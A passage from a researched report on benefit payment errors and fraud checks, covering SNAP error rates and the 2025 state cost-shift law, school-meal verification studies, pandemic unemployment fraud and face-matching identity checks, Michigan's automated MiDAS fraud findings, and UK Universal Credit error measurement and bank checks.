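| 2023 | 10.03 | 1.64 | 11.68 |
| 2024 | 9.26 | 1.67 | 10.93 |
| 2025 | 9.28 | 1.33 | 10.62 |

(Some totals differ slightly from the sum because of rounding.)

The SNAP payment error rate fell in 2025 only because underpayments fell, while overpayments rose very slightly. The rate is still well above its level before the pandemic, but the two aren't fully comparable. In 2022, USDA began counting a household's entire benefit as an error in certain cases, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*.

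USDA's announcement of the 2025 rate doesn't divide the errors between state agencies and households. For 2023, Bergh and Rosenbaum report that agencies were at fault for more than half of the money overpaid. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* (2024), which covers part of fiscal 2024, however, attributes 69 percent of the state's errors to recipients and 31 percent to agency staff. An agency that classifies its own errors has some reason to blame the recipients, though New Mexico's households may also have had more changes to report.

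Households typically have to repay an overpayment even when the agency made the mistake. States usually collect the money by reducing later benefits.

### Why an error isn't the same as fraud

If a caseworker enters a family's monthly income as $1,200 instead of $2,100, the family receives too much. This is a payment error but not fraud. If the family had hidden a second job, the overpayment would be both a payment error and fraud. If a family receives the correct benefit but illegally sells it for cash, that is fraud without a payment error.

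The error rate therefore includes some fraud and misses a lot of it. The Congressional Research Service says the rate covers mistakes by agencies and recipients as well as fraud by recipients, and that no single figure covers every kind of SNAP fraud. The state agencies' association says in CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) that the rate also misses thefts in which criminals copy benefit cards. The same article cites older federal data that put fraud losses at about $1 billion a year. Comparing that figure with the $10.1 billion in payment errors gives a rough sense of scale, but the two only partly overlap.

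USDA (2025) called the rate "not a measure of program fraud". USDA's 2026 announcement omits this statement and refers several times to waste. "Waste" isn't quite right either, because the rate includes about $1.3 billion that states should have paid to poor households but didn't.

#### Wrongly refused households

Reviewers calculate the payment error rate only from households that receive benefits. If a state wrongly refuses a family that was due $300 a month, the rate doesn't include that error, whereas paying the family $200 would have counted as a $100 error.

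States review a separate sample of households that they refused, suspended or cut off. According to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026), 43.81 percent of those decisions contained errors in fiscal 2024, and the rate exceeded 50 percent in 14 states. Reviewers count breaches of procedure as well as wrong decisions about eligibility, so a state can correctly refuse a family and still fail the review because it handled the refusal improperly. The published rate combines the two kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many eligible households went without food benefits.

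Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that states also face no penalty for wrongful denials comparable to the one for payment errors. Congress used to pay bonuses to states that did well at reaching eligible people, but abolished them in 2018.

### How the 2025 law uses the rate

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the budget law of July 2025, most states will have to pay a share from October 2027. A state with an error rate below 6 percent will pay nothing. The share is 5 percent of benefits for a rate of at least 6 but under 8 percent, 10 percent for a rate of at least 8 but under 10 percent, and 15 percent for a rate of 10 percent or more. In the first year, states can use either their 2025 or 2026 rate.

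These are much larger sums than states have faced before. Under an older penalty, Pennsylvania owed $39.5 million for its 16.61 percent error rate in fiscal 2023. A 15 percent share of that year's benefits would have been about $558 million.

Small differences in a state's error rate can be expensive. California's rate was 10.93 percent in 2025, which would cost the state about $1.9 billion. Lowering it to just below 10 percent would save roughly $630 million, but lowering it further to 8.1 percent would save nothing more.

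The law also delays payments for states with error rates of at least 13.33 percent, so Alaska, at 23.15 percent, will pay nothing in the first year. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 percent and may owe about $100 million as a result.

Chance also affects each state's measured error rate, because the 50,000 reviews average fewer than 1,000 per state. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that states' shares will vary considerably from year to year through chance alone. The older penalty allowed for this by charging a state only if, for two years in a row, USDA could be 95 percent confident that its rate was more than 5 percent above the national rate. The new shares depend on the estimate itself, so Nebraska, at 5.90 percent, could start owing about $20 million if its next sample happens to include a few more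 cases with errors.

#### Are states becoming more accurate or refusing more people?

Turman (2026) argues in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* that Congress shouldn't delay the new shares, because a delay would let states with high error rates keep charging federal taxpayers for their mistakes. States clearly take the prospect of a large bill seriously. But a state can lower its payment error rate either by training its staff better or by making it harder for families with irregular incomes to stay in the programme, since their benefits are the hardest to calculate.

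The number of people receiving SNAP fell by about 5.5 million in the year after the law passed. Congress's budget office had expected an average of 2.8 million fewer recipients in fiscal 2026 than in 2025, but figures up to July pointed to about 4.5 million fewer, according to Truthout's *SNAP Participation Losses Far Exceed CBO's Estimates* (2026). The article attributes the larger drop to paperwork that states added in anticipation of the new costs. That is plausible, but forecasts can be wrong for many reasons, and the law also tightened work rules and made some immigrants ineligible. Reviewing a sample of the people who left, in the same way as current recipients are reviewed, would give much better evidence of whether paperwork was the cause.

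Some of the new paperwork has little to do with the errors states are trying to prevent. Legislators in nine states proposed making every citizen who applies for SNAP prove their citizenship, and several of the bills passed, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026). The Center, which opposes the cuts, says legislators proposed many of the year's bills without evidence that they would reduce payment errors.

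States also have less federal money for staff. Since 1 October 2026 they have paid 75 percent of SNAP's running costs instead of half, according to NHPR's *SNAP's funding model is starting to change* (2026). Congress is considering delaying the states' shares of benefit costs. The Republican chair of the Senate Agriculture Committee wants a one-year delay and the committee's senior Democrat wants at least two years, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026).

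### How often households should report

Many SNAP errors begin when a household's income changes and the state doesn't find out. States can require households to report frequently, usually monthly, or to report most changes within about ten days. Most states now use simplified reporting for most households, usually with a form every six months. Between forms, a household must report only a few major changes, such as income rising above the programme's limit.

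Suppose a shop worker renews her benefits in January and gets more hours in February, but still earns less than the income limit. With monthly reporting, she declares the extra pay on her next form and her benefit falls. If she must report every change, she has to remember to contact the office. If she forgets, the state overpays her until it notices. With simplified reporting, she can wait for the six-month form, and her benefit stays the same until then. Reviewers don't count the difference as an error because she and the state both followed the rules.

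Simplified reporting therefore reduces measured error partly by changing what counts as an error, much as Anthropic reduced its false alarms partly by allowing more kinds of security work. The government pays some households more than their current income would justify, but it processes fewer forms and households miss fewer deadlines. For 1,000 households, monthly reporting produces 12,000 forms a year, while a six-month form and an annual renewal produce 2,000. Staff time is scarce, and Bergh and Rosenbaum note that new caseworkers often need a year or more to master the rules.

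More frequent checks can reduce errors, but some eligible people drop out. In the 1990s, many states made working households renew their benefits every three months or less. The economists Nader Kabbani and Parke Wilde found in 2003 that these short periods lowered error rates but also reduced participation among working families.

A later study of San Francisco gives clearer evidence that the renewal process itself causes people to lose benefits. The county assigned renewal interviews to different days of the month, more or less at random, but every household had the same deadline at the end of the month. Tatiana Homonoff and Jason Somerville found that households with later interviews were less likely to keep their benefits. The interview date was unrelated to how poor a household was, so the extra losses must have come from having less time to reschedule a missed interview or find documents.

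In Georgia, households that qualify for more than six months at a time must file a report halfway through that period. A state spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that this requirement accounted for about 40 percent of the state's errors, and that the rules allow "no flexibility" for an incomplete form. An incomplete form may therefore count as an error even when the family's income qualifies it for the full amount it received. Dropping the form would remove those errors, but the state would learn about changes in income later.

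### Checking a sample of school-meal applications

American schools serve free lunches to children whose family income is no more than 130 percent of the federal poverty level, and reduced-price lunches to those whose family income is above that but no more than 185 percent. In the early 2000s, most families qualified by writing their income on a form, without providing proof. Children in families that received food stamps (as SNAP was then called) or cash assistance qualified for free meals automatically.

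Each school district then asked a small sample of approved families for documents. A district could pick either 3 percent of applications at random, up to 3,000, or a smaller "focused" sample, mostly of families whose stated income was close to a limit. If a family didn't reply, the district had to end that family's free or reduced-price meals, though the family could reapply with documents.

USDA worried that many children were getting meals they didn't qualify for, and hired the research company Mathematica to investigate. *Case Study of National School Lunch Program Verification Outcomes* (Burghardt, Silva and Hulsey, 2004) examined the eligibility checks that 21 large districts made in autumn 2002. On average, half of the families didn't respond, 32 percent sent documents and kept the same benefit, 17 percent sent documents and lost some or all of it, and 1 percent qualified for more.

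The researchers then interviewed 632 of the families that hadn't responded, in detail, about who lived in the home and what they earned. Just over half qualified for at least the benefit they had lost. Among those who had been getting free meals, 51 percent still qualified for free meals, 26 percent qualified for reduced-price meals and 23 percent qualified for neither. The district had therefore moved all of the families in this group to full price when 77 percent of them qualified for free or reduced-price meals.

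So for every 100 families the districts checked, about 24 lost a benefit they fully qualified for because they didn't reply, more than the 17 whose documents showed they had been getting too much. Only about a quarter of the families who hadn't replied were back on free or reduced-price meals by 1 March. As with the missed Medicaid reports in Arkansas, failing to reply was poor evidence that someone didn't qualify. This was true even in the districts that used focused samples, where 49 percent of those who didn't reply qualified for at least their old benefit.

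The check also missed many ineligible families. Burghardt and colleagues interviewed 532 families who had sent documents and kept their benefit, and about a third did not qualify for it two or three months later. Some had started earning more in the meantime. After allowing for that, the researchers estimated that about 20 percent of the families had been ineligible when the district approved their documents.

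These numbers come from 21 districts that USDA chose for the study, nearly half of which had deliberately picked doubtful cases, so they aren't a national error rate. The interviews also came after the checks, so some of the families who seemed eligible may have had higher incomes when the letter arrived. But this would change the overall result only if it were true of a very large number of them.

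#### Did stricter proof keep ineligible families out?

USDA also tested two stricter systems over three years. Nine districts required every family to send proof with its application. Three others kept the usual form and first checked a sample of applications. If a quarter or more of the families in that sample lost some or all of their benefit, the district checked half of the remaining applications, and if a quarter of those failed, it checked everyone.

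In *Evaluation of the National School Lunch Program Application/Verification Pilot Projects* (2004), Burghardt, Gleason and colleagues compared these 12 districts with 12 similar ones that used the normal system. They interviewed about 3,000 families to estimate who really qualified. The table shows the percentage of each group that was approved, adjusted for differences between the families. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The figures for eligible pupils leave out those who qualified automatically through other programmes' records.

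| Group and approval | Normal system | Proof from everyone | Normal system | Extended checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income too high for either benefit, approved for one | 3.9 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Income too high for free meals, approved for them | 4.1 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Eligible for either benefit, approved for one | 51.1 | 42.0* | 71.1 | 62.0 |
| Eligible for free meals, approved for either benefit | 62.4 | 53.1* | 79.9 | 64.2* |

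In a district with 200 eligible pupils and 800 ineligible ones, requiring proof from everyone would have caused about 18 eligible pupils to lose their approval. It would not have excluded any of the roughly 31 ineligible pupils who were approved.

Neither system made a detectable difference to the share of approved pupils who qualified. Under the normal system, about 18 percent of pupils approved for free meals were ineligible. This is consistent with the small percentages in the first two rows because most pupils in these districts weren't poor, so a few percent of them could make up a substantial part of the much smaller group approved for free meals.

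The extended checks may have deterred or caught a few ineligible applicants, since approvals among pupils whose income was too high fell from 8.6 to 6.1 percent, but three districts are too few to tell whether this was chance. The districts had volunteered, and the nine that required proof from everyone were richer than average and included no big cities. A district with many more ineligible applicants might have caught more of them. However, the loss of eligible pupils was large enough to show up even in these small samples, so it is hard to argue that the two effects were of similar size.

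#### Asking another agency instead

Districts can verify some applications without sending families letters that may go unanswered. Logan, Cole and Kamara (2010), in *Direct Verification of School Meal Applications with Medicaid Data*, evaluated a pilot in which districts searched Medicaid and children's health insurance records for the families in their sample. A district can confirm an application if the records show an income low enough for school meals.

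The district can use Medicaid records to confirm that a family is eligible, but not to show that it is ineligible. A family may be missing from the records because it earns too much, because it never applied, or because someone spelled a child's name differently. The district still has to write to those families, and some of them won't answer.

Some schools in poor areas stopped collecting meal applications in most years. They used one year's applications to work out what share of their meals qualified for each rate of federal payment, then served every pupil free in the following years and claimed payments in the same proportions. Some better-off children ate at public expense, but no eligible child missed a free meal because a parent hadn't returned a form.

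## Self-certified unemployment claims and identity checks in the pandemic

Unemployment benefits can be worth hundreds of dollars a week, which makes them more valuable to a thief than a free school lunch. For nine months in 2020, US states paid one kind of unemployment benefit largely on the claimant's word.

Ordinary unemployment insurance relies on employers, who report their workers' wages to the state and pay a tax on them. When someone files a claim, the state usually already has a record of the job. Freelancers, contractors and people with little work history fall outside this system. Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for them on 27 March 2020.

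Applicants certified that they were able to work but had lost work for one of 11 reasons related to COVID-19, such as the closure of their workplace. They had to repeat the certification to keep receiving payments. States had no wage records to check these claims against, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023). Until the end of July 2020, anyone who qualified for at least $1 of benefit also received a federal supplement of $600 a week.

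Congress wanted the money to go out fast. Labor Department officials told the auditors that a new benefit normally takes 30 to 48 months to launch, and claims had risen tenfold within three weeks. PUA paid out about $131 billion, and the department credits it with keeping 5 million people out of poverty.

On 27 December 2020 Congress required PUA claimants to prove past or planned work and told states to verify applicants' identities. People who applied on or after 31 January 2021 generally had 21 days to send documents, while those already receiving payments had 90. But claimants had filed 81 percent of all approved claims before the end of 2020. Some states also took months to apply the new rule. Washington State began asking for documents in July 2021, when its computer system was ready, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *PUA documents required* (2021). PUA ended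 on 6 September. Even under the new law, claimants certified their own continuing eligibility, according to the Department of Labor's *UIPL 16-20 Change 4*.

### How much the states lost

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from GAO, Congress's auditor. In GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), it put fraud across all unemployment programmes, including PUA, at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid. Other official figures are much lower, mainly because they count different things:

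| Figure | Amount | Period | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States' own findings | $5.3 billion | March 2020 to March 2023 | Overpayments that states formally classed as fraud |
| Inspector general's flags | $45.6 billion | March 2020 to April 2022 | Payments with certain warning signs |
| Inspector general's projection | $76 billion | Pandemic programmes | An estimated fraud rate applied to all payments |
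| GAO's estimate | $100–135 billion | April 2020 to May 2023 | Likely fraud, from a sample and a statistical model |

Formal findings of fraud rarely include honest people, but GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) warns that they greatly understate fraud because states can't investigate every case. They also depend on how thoroughly each state investigates and reports. California reported $16.5 million in PUA overpayments of every kind, out of $32.2 billion in funding, while Colorado reported $1.1 billion out of $2.6 billion. Colorado's share was several hundred times larger, and a real difference in overpayments is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

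RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023) explains that the inspector general based its projection on a fraud rate of 8.57 percent, which it took from samples of other unemployment payments and applied to the whole $888 billion. Those samples did not include PUA. GAO drew a sample of payments, matched it against other federal databases and built a model of claims and economic conditions. GAO's range reflects a 95 percent confidence interval and uncertainty about which sampled payments were fraudulent.

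The Labor Department objected that GAO had extrapolated from a small sample and measured "fraud risk" instead of fraud, according to The Washington Times (2023). GAO replied that it had been cautious. The department has a point, since nobody proved fraud in most of these cases. But the lower projection of $76 billion used a fraud rate from programmes with stronger checks than PUA's, so a total above $100 billion seems plausible.

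By May 2023, states had recovered only $1.2 billion of the $5.3 billion they had classed as fraud. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2026) told Congress that nearly $1 billion was still unclaimed or frozen on prepaid benefit cards, most of it linked to possible fraud.

### Stolen identities and false statements

An identity check can stop an impostor who claims benefits with a stranger's name and Social Security number. A person who claims under their own name will pass the check even if they misrepresent their circumstances by inventing a lost freelance job or hiding a wage.

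Much of the evidence about PUA concerns impostors. The inspector general checked over 12 million PUA claims for a suspicious email address, a Social Security number used in several states, or a dead person's Social Security number, and found at least one of these warning signs in 10.8 percent of the claims. The figure was 0.8 percent in a programme that gave extra weeks of benefits to people who had used up their ordinary ones.

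The second programme required evidence of employment. The inspector general names self-certification as one likely reason for the fraud in PUA, alongside the large payments and hardship that people could use to justify it. Self-certification probably mattered, but comparing the two programmes doesn't isolate the effect of requiring documents. People in the second programme had already been through the ordinary system, where an employer's records supported their claims, so fraudsters who wanted money quickly had little reason to start there.

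Michigan is unusual in having separate official estimates for identity fraud and for false claims of eligibility. The State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer solidifies anti fraud measures to protect unemployed workers* (2021) reports estimates by the consulting firm Deloitte for March 2020 to September 2021. The state paid an estimated $2.7–2.8 billion to likely impostors and $5.6–5.7 billion to real claimants who had probably misrepresented their eligibility. If these estimates are right, even a perfect identity check would have prevented only about a third of the losses.

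These are estimates of likely fraud, and the state formally proved very little of it. Michigan reported $4.4 billion in PUA overpayments but classed only $3.4 million as fraud. This was partly because the state's claims software couldn't make fraud findings about PUA eligibility, even when someone had sent false documents, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023).

Deloitte also found that both kinds of fraud fell steeply after the first months. Likely impostors received 9.7 percent of payments up to October 2020 and 0.46 percent over the following year, while likely misrepresentation fell from 20.1 to 0.11 percent, according to WGVU News (2021). Better identity checks could explain much of the drop in impostor fraud but not the larger drop in misrepresentation. The new document rule may have reduced misrepresentation, though investigators had also had less time to discover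 false statements in the newer claims.

Michigan said it had prevented another $43.7 billion in fraud, more than it paid in benefits over the same period. That figure depends on an estimate of what the blocked claims would have cost, and it doesn't show how many of them came from real workers.

### The document-and-selfie check

Hantz (2023) reported for the inspector general, in *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service*, that at least 24 of the 53 state and territorial unemployment agencies had hired companies that used face recognition by early 2023. Software compared a claimant's selfie with an identity document, as in the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic now use. ID.me, the best-known supplier, also looked for the person in financial and telephone records. Anyone the software couldn't verify could join a video call with an employee.

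Twenty-two of the 24 agencies told the inspector general that these contractors had reduced improper payments. Hantz's memo gives no national total for the claims the contractors stopped or for the genuine claimants who failed the identity checks.

The most detailed figures come from a letter ID.me sent to Congress (ID.me, 2022). In July 2020, Florida invited about 52,000 claimants whom the state's own software had flagged as possible fraudsters to verify their identity. By the company's account, about 26 percent tried and 86 percent of those passed, so roughly 11,600 people, or 22 percent of those flagged, were apparently who they said they were. In Georgia, about 19,000 of 78,000 flagged claimants tried and more than 14,000 passed.

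The state had therefore been delaying thousands of people whose identities were genuine, and ID.me says it cleared the Floridians within 24 hours. Many of those who never tried to verify their identity were presumably thieves, but not trying is weak evidence of theft, since Arkansas's Medicaid members and the families in the school-meal study often failed to answer official letters even though they qualified. Passing the check also didn't establish a right to benefits, because ID.me told Congress that it confirmed only identity and left eligibility to the states.

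#### Waiting for a person

ID.me says that 85 to 90 percent of users finished the identity check in minutes without help. The other 10 to 15 percent went to video calls. In April 2021 the average wait for a call was over four hours in 14 of 21 states, and nearly ten hours in North Dakota, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022).

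A wait that long could amount to a refusal for someone sharing a phone or using a library computer. ID.me had removed the option to book an appointment because it thought bookings were "hindering efficiency". The average wait in New Jersey was six minutes. The state had also hired another company to check people in person, which probably diverted much of the demand from the video line.

The subcommittee also examined a claim by ID.me's chief executive that the country had lost more than $400 billion to unemployment fraud, about three times the top of GAO's later range. The company couldn't show how it had calculated the figure. One of the sources it cited, a Heritage Foundation estimate, had relied on ID.me's number. The chief executive denied using the claim to win business, according to The Tax Adviser.

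#### Whose faces the software misreads

Face-matching software can reject a genuine claimant because the selfie and the document don't seem to match, or accept a thief who looks enough like the victim. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the software for the US government, found in 2019 that wrongful rejection rates ranged from below 0.5 percent to above 10 percent across products. Depending on its supplier, a state checking a million genuine claimants could therefore wrongly reject fewer than 5,000 of them or more than 100,000.

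Wrongful rejections were often more common among women and younger people. When photographs were poor, they were also generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST concluded in 2022 that bad photography, including underexposed pictures of people with dark skin, caused much of this gap, and that better cameras or more tolerant software could reduce it. Wrongful matches were more common for Asian and African American faces even in good photographs, which leaves those groups more vulnerable to impostors.

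NIST tested software, not benefit offices, so its rates don't show how many claimants lost money. Oregon came closer to measuring that when it paused its automated checks and compared how often different groups completed them. It found differences between some groups, though the study couldn't establish the cause. The state responded with a campaign to reach claimants who needed help.

The options after a failed identity check also varied. Some states offered a telephone call, a paper form or an office visit, but a claimant could also be denied and have to begin a formal dispute. At least 13 of the 24 contracts didn't require the company to destroy the data it had collected.

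The Labor Department has since offered states a national identity check, which people can complete through the government's Login.gov service or at a post office. According to the Department of Labor (2024), nearly 2,300 people in Texas were able to use the post-office service after Hurricane Beryl hit in July 2024. States still paid only 85.1 percent of unemployment money accurately in fiscal 2025, according to the federal record *Federal State Unemployment Insurance*. Identity checks would not stop common errors such as real people claiming benefits after they return to work.

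### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan had made the opposite mistake a few years before the pandemic. After the 2008 recession, its unemployment agency was deep in debt to the federal government, and the state's auditor found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The agency bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began deciding fraud cases by itself in October 2013.

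MiDAS compared claimants' statements with other records, such as wages reported by employers. Claimants who later sued in federal court, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, described how it found conflicts where there were none. Suppose a carpenter earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. MiDAS spreads that over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so the carpenter appears to have been working while claiming benefits. Australia later made a similar error with annual incomes.

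The system then sent a questionnaire asking the person to explain the conflict and whether they had meant to mislead the agency. Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. Someone who didn't answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding, with a demand for the money and a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state took wages and tax refunds to collect the debt.

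The state's computer system treated a mismatch as proof of an overpayment and a claimant's failure to respond as proof of intent. The state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked its results, according to Bridge Michigan.

No emergency excused this. MiDAS looked back six years, so some claims dated from 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state would have lost very little by waiting a few weeks for an investigator.

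The first review covered 22,427 automated findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A wider review in 2017 took in 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. MIRS News Service gives the results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
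| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Human review seems to have halved the error rate, although the cases that reached investigators may have been stronger to begin with. The remaining error rate of 44 percent is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Investigators reviewed cases that the computer had already labelled suspicious, and they may have trusted the label.

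Appeals corrected even less. According to the State of Michigan, only 4,955 cases from the same period, about 7 percent of the total, had gone through an appeal. Many people didn't know there was a decision to appeal until the money disappeared.

The state refunded $20.8 million after the 2017 review, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Claimants had sued for damages in 2015, and the state fought them until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive compensation. The state then settled for $20 million, though Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone wrongly accused could claim a share. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

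By the pandemic, Michigan was using people to review some suspicious claims, but there were far too many for them to handle. About 800,000 fraud investigations were still open in December 2022, and the agency had paid nothing on nearly 80 percent of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Most may have been attempted thefts, but any genuine PUA claimant among them had been waiting at least 15 months.

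## Checking declared income against records in Britain and Australia

American states had employers' wage records for ordinary unemployment claims, but little more than the claimant's word for pandemic ones. Britain's Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay, uses both employers' records and claimants' own declarations to calculate a single monthly payment. It cost £79.2 billion in the year to March 2026.

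### How payroll reports set the payment

British employers report each employee's pay to the tax authority on or before payday. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, uses these figures to calculate each claimant's next payment. For most working claimants, the payment falls by 55 pence for each extra pound of take-home pay. If a shop assistant takes home an extra £200, her payment falls by £110 without her reporting anything.

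A self-employed window cleaner has no employer to report his earnings, so he declares his income and expenses himself each month. The Department for Work and Pensions also relies largely on claimants to say whether they live with a partner and how much they have saved. Savings between £6,000 and £16,000 reduce the payment, and anyone with more than £16,000 usually gets nothing.

In 2018 the Department for Work and Pensions expected Universal Credit to reduce fraud and error by about £1.6 billion a year compared with the benefits it replaced, with half of the reduction coming from the use of payroll data. The *Welfare trends report* (2026) by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official economic forecaster, concludes that the reduction didn't happen, because gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

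The gains came mostly from employees. The old tax credits were based on estimated annual income and corrected at the end of the year, by which time many families had received too much. These temporary overpayments averaged 1.7 percent of spending on the affected benefits, and Universal Credit eliminated them by using monthly payroll data. But it also applied the savings limit to former tax-credit claimants, who had never faced one, and the government had no records to check the savings they declared. Overpayments caused by undeclared savings rose from 0.2 to 1.4 percent of spending.

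### What DWP's sample found

DWP estimates error by investigating a random sample of claims. Its staff reviewed 3,998 Universal Credit claims for 2025-26, about 0.07 percent of the total, according to its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). They looked for conflicts in the department's own data, then interviewed claimants, usually by telephone, and checked their answers against evidence.

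DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports that 8.5 percent of Universal Credit spending, or £6.72 billion, was overpaid. DWP classed £5.42 billion of this as fraud, £690 million as honest mistakes by claimants and £610 million as mistakes by officials. The overpayment rate had been 9.5 percent the year before, but the sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason for the fall. About 21 in 100 claimants received too much.

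The Office for Budget Responsibility divides the overpayments by cause. The amounts below apply its percentages to DWP's total.

| What was wrong | Share of overpayments | Approximate amount | Main evidence DWP has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 31% | £2.1 billion | Payroll reports for employees, the claimant's word for the self-employed |
| Who lives in the household | 24% | £1.6 billion | The claimant's word |
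| Savings | 16% | £1.1 billion | The claimant's word |
| Housing costs | 10% | £0.7 billion | The claimant's word and tenancy documents |
| Other or unknown | 19% | £1.3 billion | Varies |

Income is the largest cause even though DWP has good records of wages. Self-employment explains much of this, and DWP says it accounts for most of the fraud involving earnings. In 2019-20, before the pandemic, self-employed people made up 5 percent of claimants, but overpayments related to self-employment were 17 percent of the total. That gap is large, but it exaggerates the effect of missing records because many of the other claimants had no earnings to hide.

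The State Pension depends mainly on a person's age and the contributions in their National Insurance record, and DWP overpaid only 0.2 percent of it. Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes, had an overpayment rate of 10 percent, and more than half of that came from undeclared savings and long stays abroad. Both benefits go to older people, so a difference in honesty seems unlikely to explain the fiftyfold gap. But Pension Credit's rules are also more complicated, so people have more chances to make mistakes.

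#### Errors against the claimant

DWP underpaid £350 million of Universal Credit, or 0.4 percent. This figure covers only mistakes by officials. If a claimant forgets to report something that would have increased the payment, DWP calls the missing money "unfulfilled eligibility" and publishes it separately. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts this at £3.7 billion across all benefits, three times the official underpayments. SNAP's error rate, by contrast, adds underpayments to overpayments.

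The legal reason for the separation is that claimants aren't entitled to the extra money until they report the change. But a reader who sees only the headline figures would think claimants' mistakes are nearly always in their own favour.

DWP's reviewers can class an overpayment as fraud on suspicion, without the proof a court would require. They also assume fraud when someone fails to supply evidence and the claim ends. Until recently, if that person returned to the benefit, DWP restarted payments without checking the missing evidence, so the assumed fraud stayed in the statistics. DWP now checks the evidence and removes the fraud from the statistics if the evidence is good. Applying this change lowered estimated Universal Credit fraud for 2024-25 by £130 million.

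#### What happened when DWP stopped checking

At the start of the pandemic, DWP relaxed its checks on identity, household circumstances and tenancies to handle a surge in new claims. It also suspended the "minimum income floor", under which it assumes that established self-employed claimants earn at least a set amount, whatever they report. In 2020-21, overpayments were 25.8 percent of spending on people who began claiming during the first year of the pandemic, compared with 9.8 percent for earlier claimants.

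New claimants normally have higher error rates, and many of this group were self-employed, but the Office for Budget Responsibility thinks the missing checks were probably the main cause of the increase. DWP estimated that suspending the floor alone raised the error rate by between 0.7 and 1.5 percent of spending. Part of that increase came from a change in what counted as an error. When the floor applies, DWP assumes a minimum income, so claimants gain nothing by hiding earnings below it. Those who really earn less get a smaller payment, but this isn't counted as an error.

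In 2021 DWP went back over about 600,000 of the pandemic claims. It closed around 8 percent and corrected overpayments on another 4 percent.

Checking at this scale takes many staff. The number of DWP staff working on fraud and error rose from 4,700 in 2020-21 to 15,000 in 2025-26. One large programme, which reviews the claims that seem most likely to be wrong, saved an estimated £0.7 billion in a year and cost £0.3 billion. The National Audit Office has refused to give DWP's accounts a clean opinion for 38 years running because of fraud and error. It now considers a fraud and error rate below 1 percent unfeasible without redesigning the benefits or paying for much more intensive checks.

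DWP could make some cheaper improvements. The auditors point out that it overpaid £62 million because it didn't take account of claimants' income from other benefits, even though it often had the figures in its own systems.

### Asking the banks

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, passed in December 2025, gives the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) a way to check savings. DWP can send a bank an "eligibility verification notice" with criteria for finding accounts that may break a benefit's rules. The criteria include having more than £16,000 while claiming Universal Credit, and appearing to be abroad for more than four weeks while receiving Pension Credit. The government doesn't plan to publish the full list.

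The consumer group Which? reports in *Can the DWP check your bank account* that the bank searches accounts that receive benefits and the customer's other accounts at the same bank. The bank then sends DWP the names, dates of birth and account details of the people it finds, and says which criterion they met. DWP promises not to decide anyone's entitlement on this information alone, because some savings don't count towards the limit.

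In *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*, the minister responsible, Western (2026), announced the final codes of practice in May 2026. DWP has committed to a "test and learn" period for new powers under the Act, according to *Banks’ and EMIs’ new information and account direct deduction obligations* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The Office for Budget Responsibility expects the bank checks to reduce fraud and error by only £0.3 billion in 2030-31. The checks would miss a claimant who keeps £20,000 at a bank that doesn't receive the benefit. They would also miss someone with an undeclared £10,000, who should get a reduced payment but doesn't meet the £16,000 criterion.

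The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity, opposed the power. CPAG's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025) argues that banks will watch low-income families simply because they receive benefits, and that more families who have done nothing wrong will face investigations. In CPAG's experience, suspending benefits during an investigation can leave a family destitute. The limits on what banks can send partly address the privacy objection, but they don't help a family whose payments stop while DWP works out whose money is in the account.

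### The same pattern in tax

Tax authorities have studied self-reporting for longer than most benefit agencies, and they can compare many kinds of income. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, groups income by how much of it someone other than the taxpayer reports. It estimates a misreporting rate of 1 percent for wages, where the employer both reports the pay and deducts the tax. The rate is 6 percent where someone else reports most of the income but doesn't deduct tax. It is 55 percent for income from unincorporated non-farm businesses, which has little or no outside reporting.

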